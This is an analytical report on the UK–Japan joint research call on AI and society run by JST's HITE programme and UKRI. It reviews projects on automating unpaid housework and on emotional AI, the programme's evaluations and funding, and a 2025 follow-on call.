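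Nagase concluded that Japanese women do most of the housework mainly because they earn less and work shorter paid hours, not because of beliefs about women's duties. The experiment only partly supports this, because it is easier to choose the sensible option in a questionnaire than at home, where one's family has expectations. Beliefs about women's duties may also be one reason women earn less.

#### From forecasts to hours

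To estimate how much time people would save, the researchers combined the experts' forecasts with the public's willingness to use the technology and data on how people spend their time. Suppose people in one age group each cook for 10 hours a week. If automation saves 44% of that time, the experts' average for housework, each user gains 4.4 hours. If half the group uses it, the average gain is 2.2 hours, or 22%. The team's simulation gave a similar result for people in their forties, who would save about 20% of their housework time. For childcare, the estimated saving was about 6% in Japan but 2% in Britain, because few British women wanted the technology.

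The simulation also projected that in 2060 Japan will be short of 2.6% of the housework it needs, 12.8% of the care for adults and 19.3% of the childcare, if people of each age still need and do as much unpaid work as in 2015. Automation would save 15.5%, 14.3% and 4.9% respectively, which would cover the shortages in housework and adult care but leave most of the shortage in childcare.

An earlier simulation by Hertog and colleagues, published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2023, used forecasts for paid jobs instead. For cooking, the researchers took the probability that machines would replace professional cooks and cut the time families spend cooking by the same percentage. This method is much weaker, because a 60% chance that cooks lose their jobs doesn't mean that a family will spend 60% less time cooking.

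On this basis, automation could raise women's part-time employment by about 6% in Japan and 4% in Britain, with smaller gains in full-time work. If people used all the time they saved to do paid work, national income could rise by 15% in Japan and 25% in Britain. These figures are best treated as upper limits. Two members of Nagase's team found that when higher overtime rates led Japanese men to work shorter hours, the men spent the extra time on leisure. People may well do the same with time saved on housework.

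Dividing the 65 experts by country, sex and three professions leaves about five in each group, which is very few for explaining why Japanese company engineers gave such cautious forecasts. The experts also answered before ChatGPT came out. AI has since advanced fastest at working with language and software, which may help more with planning meals or teaching children than with washing or lifting. If so, the experts may have put the tasks in the wrong order. The five-year forecasts fell due in 2025 and 2026, so researchers could now check them against new time-use surveys.

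Nagase and a colleague found that in Japanese households that bought labour-saving appliances during the pandemic, women did less housework and men did more. The appliances may have made it easier for men to help, but couples who already shared the work may also have been more likely to buy them. Richer households bought more of them, so automation may mostly benefit people who can already afford help.

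The JST panel judged the project's results "sufficient" and valued the data highly. It also noted the attention the expert forecasts received after they were published in *PLOS ONE*, including BBC coverage. Its main reservation was about the model household, a couple with children or an elderly relative to look after. More and more people in Japan live alone, with no spouse to share the housework.

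### Emotional AI in Cities

Andrew McStay's team at Bangor and Peter Mantello's at Ritsumeikan Asia Pacific University studied emotion recognition technology, or "emotional AI", which is software that infers what people feel from signs such as facial expression, tone of voice, choice of words or heartbeat. The Tokyo company Empath, for example, sells a system that estimates the mood of callers and staff at call centres. The teams asked how people could live well with such systems and what rules would be needed.

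The Japanese team interviewed companies, including SoftBank Robotics and Toyota, and commissioned two national online surveys, one on attitudes to emotion recognition in education, the home, security and commerce, and the other on healthcare. Mantello (2023) reported in *Emotional AI in Cities* that each survey had at least 2,000 respondents, with 400 or more from each age group from the twenties to the sixties, which makes the groups easy to compare. The surveys included nobody over 70, although the team expected elderly patients to be among the main users of machines that respond to feelings.

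Mantello's report describes the design of the surveys in detail but refers readers to the team's journal articles for the results. Those articles cover subjects such as students' views of automated managers and clinic visitors' acceptance of emotional AI. The report doesn't state whether British and Japanese people differed, which was the question the project was meant to answer.

In February 2022, 46 people in Japan took part in online workshops, with separate sessions for people aged 18 to 35, people over 65, people with special needs and foreign workers. Each group played through an interactive story about a day in a life full of emotional AI. The researchers chose a story because people who are new to a technology tend to ask how it works and say little about what it would be like to live with. The groups were well chosen, since systems that misread unfamiliar faces or accents are likely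 to do most harm to people such as foreign workers. The report records only that reactions were positive and opinions diverse.

Four people from security, healthcare and business attended a policy workshop in April 2023. They discussed problems such as biased algorithms and the collection of data without people's knowledge, and agreed that companies had to win the public's trust.

#### Can a machine read feelings?

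A more basic objection to the technology is that expressions may not reliably show what people feel. Many companies in the field rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that certain emotions look the same on every face. Mantello calls the theory discredited and notes that scientists don't agree on what emotions are or how they appear in different cultures. If an office worker frowns when concentrating, a system that treats frowns as anger could report a bad attitude to the manager. A sharper camera would detect the frown more accurately but wouldn't correct the misinterpretation.

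Engineers in the field reply that better algorithms will eventually allow for such differences. Mantello answers that greater accuracy would require companies to collect far more private data about people's bodies and behaviour, so the technology could become more reliable only by becoming more intrusive.

The team did not conclude that people should reject emotion recognition. Mantello thinks that machines able to respond to feelings will be essential in caring for the elderly and for patients with cognitive illnesses, and he asks for oversight. He also gives the example of a sensor that warns when a firefighter's heart rate is dangerously high. The sensor is useful, but it is a poor argument for emotion recognition because it can save the firefighter's life without detecting what the firefighter feels. The team's position would have been clearer if it had separated measuring a pulse from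 inferring a mood, since both raise questions of privacy but the inference also raises the question of accuracy.

Mantello also warns that Western companies sell their systems around the world without adapting them to local cultures. This may be true in general, but it doesn't fit Britain and Japan well, because his own report describes the Japanese company NEC as a leading supplier of facial recognition in Britain. British users may therefore also have to put up with systems built on foreign assumptions.

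JST evaluated this project less favourably than the other two. Its *Research and Development Project Post-Evaluation Report* (2024) rates the project "satisfactory" and praises its 28 papers, but calls the analysis "somewhat superficial". The evaluators criticised the team for not clearly defining emotional AI or distinguishing between systems that read faces, voices and text. They couldn't tell which findings supported the team's general conclusions. They had also hoped to learn whether the British and the Japanese differ in their acceptance of the technology, and what rules should follow from that. They described the prospects for using the results as "potentially hopeful yet limited".

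There is little evidence of influence on policy. Bangor University's *Emotional AI in Cities* page links the project to a case study of McStay's influence on policy, which the university submitted to REF2021, a national assessment of British research. That assessment covered effects up to the end of 2020, when the project was less than a year old, so most of the influence probably came from McStay's earlier work.

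## How the programme was run and judged, and what followed

Kokuryo wrote in his final report that he met each HITE team as soon as the selectors had chosen it and told its members that publishing papers was not the final goal. He wanted them to get neglected issues onto the public agenda, propose policies and give developers advice they could use. The teams also had to turn their findings into general methods for the co-evolution platform and stay in close contact with HITE's managers and the other projects.

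Two earlier projects illustrate what he had in mind. In 2016, engineers building robots out of molecules applied to HITE because they could find nobody in Japan to study the ethical and legal risks with them. A group of social scientists applied separately with a plan for assessing new technologies, but had few contacts in information technology. HITE introduced the two groups, and together they drew up guidelines for developing molecular robots.

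HITE encouraged such partnerships in several ways. Its teams and managers met at an annual retreat, and the editor Arina Tsukada produced a magazine of conversations between researchers from different projects. HITE also assigned two or three advisers to each of the 18 projects from its first three calls. Kokuryo does not mention advisers for the six UK–Japan projects, and the pandemic interrupted the retreats soon after those projects began.

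### The teams' part in joint activities

HITE's most ambitious joint activities were with two other research programmes. One was a JST project on connecting brains with AI, whose experiments included implanting sensor chips in rats. Between December 2020 and March 2023, HITE researchers talked with the project's scientists about its ethical problems and surveyed 2,000 members of the public and 108 researchers. The brain project then published a statement on the ethics of its work.

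The other partner was a government programme on "cybernetic avatars", technologies that extend what people can do physically and mentally. The government hoped that avatars would raise productivity as the workforce shrank, while the engineers also wanted to help disabled and older people to work. These aims can conflict, because output per worker falls when less productive people take jobs. HITE proposed dividing output by the whole population instead:

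output ÷ population = output per worker × (workers ÷ population)

Suppose 50 out of 100 people work, each producing 10 units, and avatars then allow another 10 people to work, each producing 4 units. Output per worker falls from 10 to 9, but output per head of population rises from 5 to 5.4. HITE called output per head of population "inclusive productivity". It is close to national income per head, and it leaves out wellbeing, which the participants had hoped to include but could not agree how to measure.

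In his account of these two partnerships, Kokuryo mainly credits HITE's managers and researchers from earlier projects. People from the UK–Japan teams appear more often at public events. Between October 2020 and March 2021, HITE held six online seminars with Academyhills, the adult education business of the property company Mori Building. Osamu Sakura of the PATH-AI team took part in all six. Sumida spoke at a joint seminar in 2022, on the role people will have in science as it becomes more digital.

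Some researchers also worked with people from earlier HITE projects. Nakagawa and Arisa Ema, who had led a project from the 2016 call, wrote a policy proposal on how Japan should respond to the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Yuichi Washida, another 2016 project leader, joined the project on courts and introduced horizon scanning, a forecasting method in which people collect reports of developments that depart from present trends and build scenarios from them. According to the Centre for Business Research, the British team summarised about 100 news articles, blog posts and opinion pieces for the Cambridge workshop on AI and work.

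These links came partly from earlier acquaintance. Ema and Nakagawa had worked in the same RIKEN centre, and Washida was Sumida's colleague at Hitotsubashi. Inatani, whose work on agile governance is Kokuryo's only example of the platform's functions from the six projects, had belonged to a HITE team since 2017. Everyone from the six projects whom Kokuryo names in these activities worked on the Japanese side, so there is little sign that HITE's network reached the British researchers except through their Japanese partners.

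### The pandemic and the final costs

The projects began in January 2020, just before governments restricted travel and meetings because of the pandemic. Sumida's team visited Cambridge in early March for a planning meeting and workshop. Lockdowns followed, and the two teams formally stopped work for three months. They had planned a second Cambridge workshop for December 2020 but could not hold it until March 2023. The delay meant that ChatGPT came out between their Tokyo and Cambridge workshops, which made the results hard to compare.

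All six Japanese teams received extensions. Kokuryo's report gives their end dates and direct costs:

| Project | Japanese leader | End date | Direct costs (¥ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Systems and Artificial Intelligence | Sumida | December 2023 | 24.2 |
| Rule of Law in the Age of AI | Inatani | September 2023 | 25.3 |
| PATH-AI | Nakagawa | March 2023 | 24.0 |
| Ensuring the Benefits of AI in Healthcare for All | Yamamoto | December 2023 | 23.1 |
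| The Future of Unpaid Work | Nagase | December 2023 | 25.3 |
| Emotional AI in Cities | Mantello | September 2023 | 22.7 |

HITE spent ¥144.6 million on the six UK–Japan projects, or 18% of its ¥787.5 million in direct costs. They made up a quarter of its 24 projects but cost it less on average, at ¥24.1 million each compared with ¥34.3 million for the earlier 18.

The extensions brought little extra money. At the planned ¥7.7 million a year, three years of work would have cost ¥23.1 million. No team received more than ¥2.2 million above that, although three worked for about a year longer than planned. Those three had more time to recover from the pandemic but could not have hired many more people. On the British side, the funders awarded £2.4 million, an average of £400,000 a project, including some overheads.

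### The 2024 evaluation of HITE

Kokuryo led the panel that judged the individual projects, but a separate committee at RISTEX judged HITE itself. Takayuki Hayashi of the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies in Tokyo chaired the committee, and none of its eight members had a stake in the programme. In April 2024 it published a mostly favourable evaluation. It called the progress from a workshop with the ESRC to a joint call "ideal", and said no earlier RISTEX programme had used anything like the joint selection board. It urged RISTEX to use the experience elsewhere.

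This praise was for how the funders had worked together. The committee had little chance to consider the six teams' findings, because five of the teams were due to report in January 2024, the same month it questioned Kokuryo. It also complained that it couldn't tell from his report how HITE rated the results of individual projects or where HITE thought they fell short.

The committee's main criticism was that the goal of the co-evolution platform was too vague for anyone to say whether HITE had achieved it or, if not, why. It saw prototypes of some parts of a platform but no settled way to keep them going. The committee had already raised this problem in its mid-term evaluation of March 2019, two months before the joint call opened, when it asked what the finished platform would look like, who would use it and where.

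Kokuryo answered that HITE itself was the platform. He listed six functions it had performed, such as spotting future problems, creating shared concepts and helping outside organisations find solutions, and concluded that the programme had broadly met its goal. The committee valued the list, which gives future programmes something to copy. But the platform was supposed to be a lasting forum that outlived the programme, and if HITE was the platform, it lost its funding when the programme closed.

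HITE also came to define najimi as a state in which technology and a better society develop together, and people can resolve conflicts between the technology and the kind of society they want. About a third of the projects that had finished by then described it similarly, as a balance that needs constant adjustment. HITE's advisers compared the idea with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and ethical principles.

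The committee accepted the new definition as a reasonable outcome. In 2019 it had also asked HITE to settle on an English expression and discuss it abroad. The joint call used the phrase "a familiar relationship between information technology and humanity", which Kokuryo later found too static. By December 2023 HITE had still not properly discussed a better translation, despite almost four years of funding research with British partners.

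#### Generative AI

The committee would have liked more from HITE and its projects on generative AI, which spread after the programme had chosen its last projects. Kokuryo acknowledged the gap and left the subject to whoever continued the work. The committee accepted that nobody before 2022 could have foreseen the technology's rapid spread, and asked RISTEX to make it easier to reorganise or extend projects when technology changes.

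The UK–Japan teams were in the best position to respond to ChatGPT. When it appeared in November 2022, all six of their projects were still running, while 17 of the 18 earlier projects had ended. Sumida's team used GPT-4 to read court judgments, but the other teams had already designed their main surveys and experiments and had little money to start again.

#### Who would pay to continue

Kokuryo considered three ways to keep the platform going. An independent association would need a rich and reliable sponsor, which he thought unrealistic. Universities could take over some of the contacts and know-how, since several were opening centres for the ethical, legal and social study of technology. JST could also keep funding similar programmes, though he doubted that it could maintain a permanent research body of its own.

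He argued that funding should be steady for a practical reason: Japanese officials change posts often, so those who negotiate international rules on AI need researchers who know the history of the discussions, and many of these researchers work unpaid. The committee agreed that RISTEX should continue to fund such work and went further than Kokuryo, suggesting that RISTEX could become a permanent base for it.

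In late 2023 HITE surveyed its project teams. Of the 16 that replied, 11 said their research would not have happened without the programme, and 13 said it had widened their contacts among researchers. However, eight teams did not reply, and grant holders have reason to speak well of their funder. Kokuryo did not report the UK–Japan teams' answers separately.

### The British evaluation

UKRI commissioned a separate evaluation of the fund that had paid for the British half of the call. In *Evaluation of the Fund for International Collaboration (FIC)*, Rosemberg and Brown (2025) examined seven of the fund's partnerships with foreign funders, including the one with JST. They found that language was a difficulty at first and that the two sides had to reconcile their ways of reviewing applications. Frequent contact between the programme managers helped the two sides overcome both problems.

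According to the evaluators, the funders trusted each other more and better understood their shared interests in AI after the partnership, but had no money to continue it. The British government had announced in 2022 that it would not renew the fund. The loss of the fund alone does not explain why the partnership stalled. Britain's Medical Research Council had used the same fund to work with a Japanese medical research agency, and the two later ran two more calls with money from the fund's replacement, the International Science Partnerships Fund.

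Rosemberg and Brown also thought that goodwill from the work with JST had helped a UK–Japan programme on the effects of COVID-19, launched in 2021. They were probably referring to a call that UKRI ran with another Japanese funder, the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. According to UKRI's *UK Japanese collaboration to address COVID-19 challenges*, the call was open to all the social sciences, arts and humanities, with £3.5 million from Britain and ¥300 million from Japan.

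### The 2025 call on human-centred AI

JST and UKRI opened another joint call on AI in 2025, but with a different purpose. The British funder this time was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). JST ran the call under ASPIRE, a scheme that connects leading researchers in Japan with those abroad and sends young scientists to work with them. JST (2026) reported that 85 teams applied and four won funding, a success rate of under 5%, compared with 19% in 2019.

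The grants were much larger, at up to £1.5 million in Britain and ¥280 million in Japan for each project over about five years, according to UKRI's *Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in advancing human-centred AI*. The British maximum was nearly four times the average award in 2019, and the Japanese maximum was more than nine times the old limit of ¥30 million. The two halves of a project could now have roughly equal budgets. JST expected about 70% of the Japanese side's direct costs to go towards building international networks and supporting young researchers, including stays of around a year in Britain.

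The 2019 call required most of the work to be in the social sciences, arts and humanities. The 2025 call required more than half of each project to fall within EPSRC's field, according to UKRI's *Japan-UK joint call for collaborations in advancing human-centred AI FAQs*. The funders wanted new technology, and applicants who planned only to apply technology had to justify doing so. Social scientists could take part, and applicants had to consider the social effects of their work, but these effects were no longer the main subject.

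The winning projects, listed in JST's *先端国際共同研究推進事業（ASPIRE） 日本－英国共同研究「AI・情報分野」 2025年度新規課題の決定について* (2026), reflect this change. One team will study how to keep AI reliable when its training data are contaminated. Another will build glasses that translate between speech and sign language. A third will develop AI and robots for factories and assess how they affect workers' wellbeing.

The fourth is most similar to the 2019 projects. Ken Satoh of Japan's Research Organization of Information and Systems and Francesca Toni of Imperial College London plan a system that extracts arguments from past breaches of laws and other rules, then uses them to detect new breaches by generative AI. Deakin and Sumida also worked on legal reasoning by computer, but they asked where the law should limit it, whereas Satoh and Toni want to use it to keep AI within the law.

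None of the 12 principal investigators from 2019 leads any of the four new projects. The Cambridge and Hitotsubashi teams have continued to work together, but the follow-on grant that the Centre for Business Research lists went only to Cambridge researchers. The Keynes Fund awarded it to Deakin and his colleague Linda Shuku to study historical cases on poor relief and compensation for injured workers.
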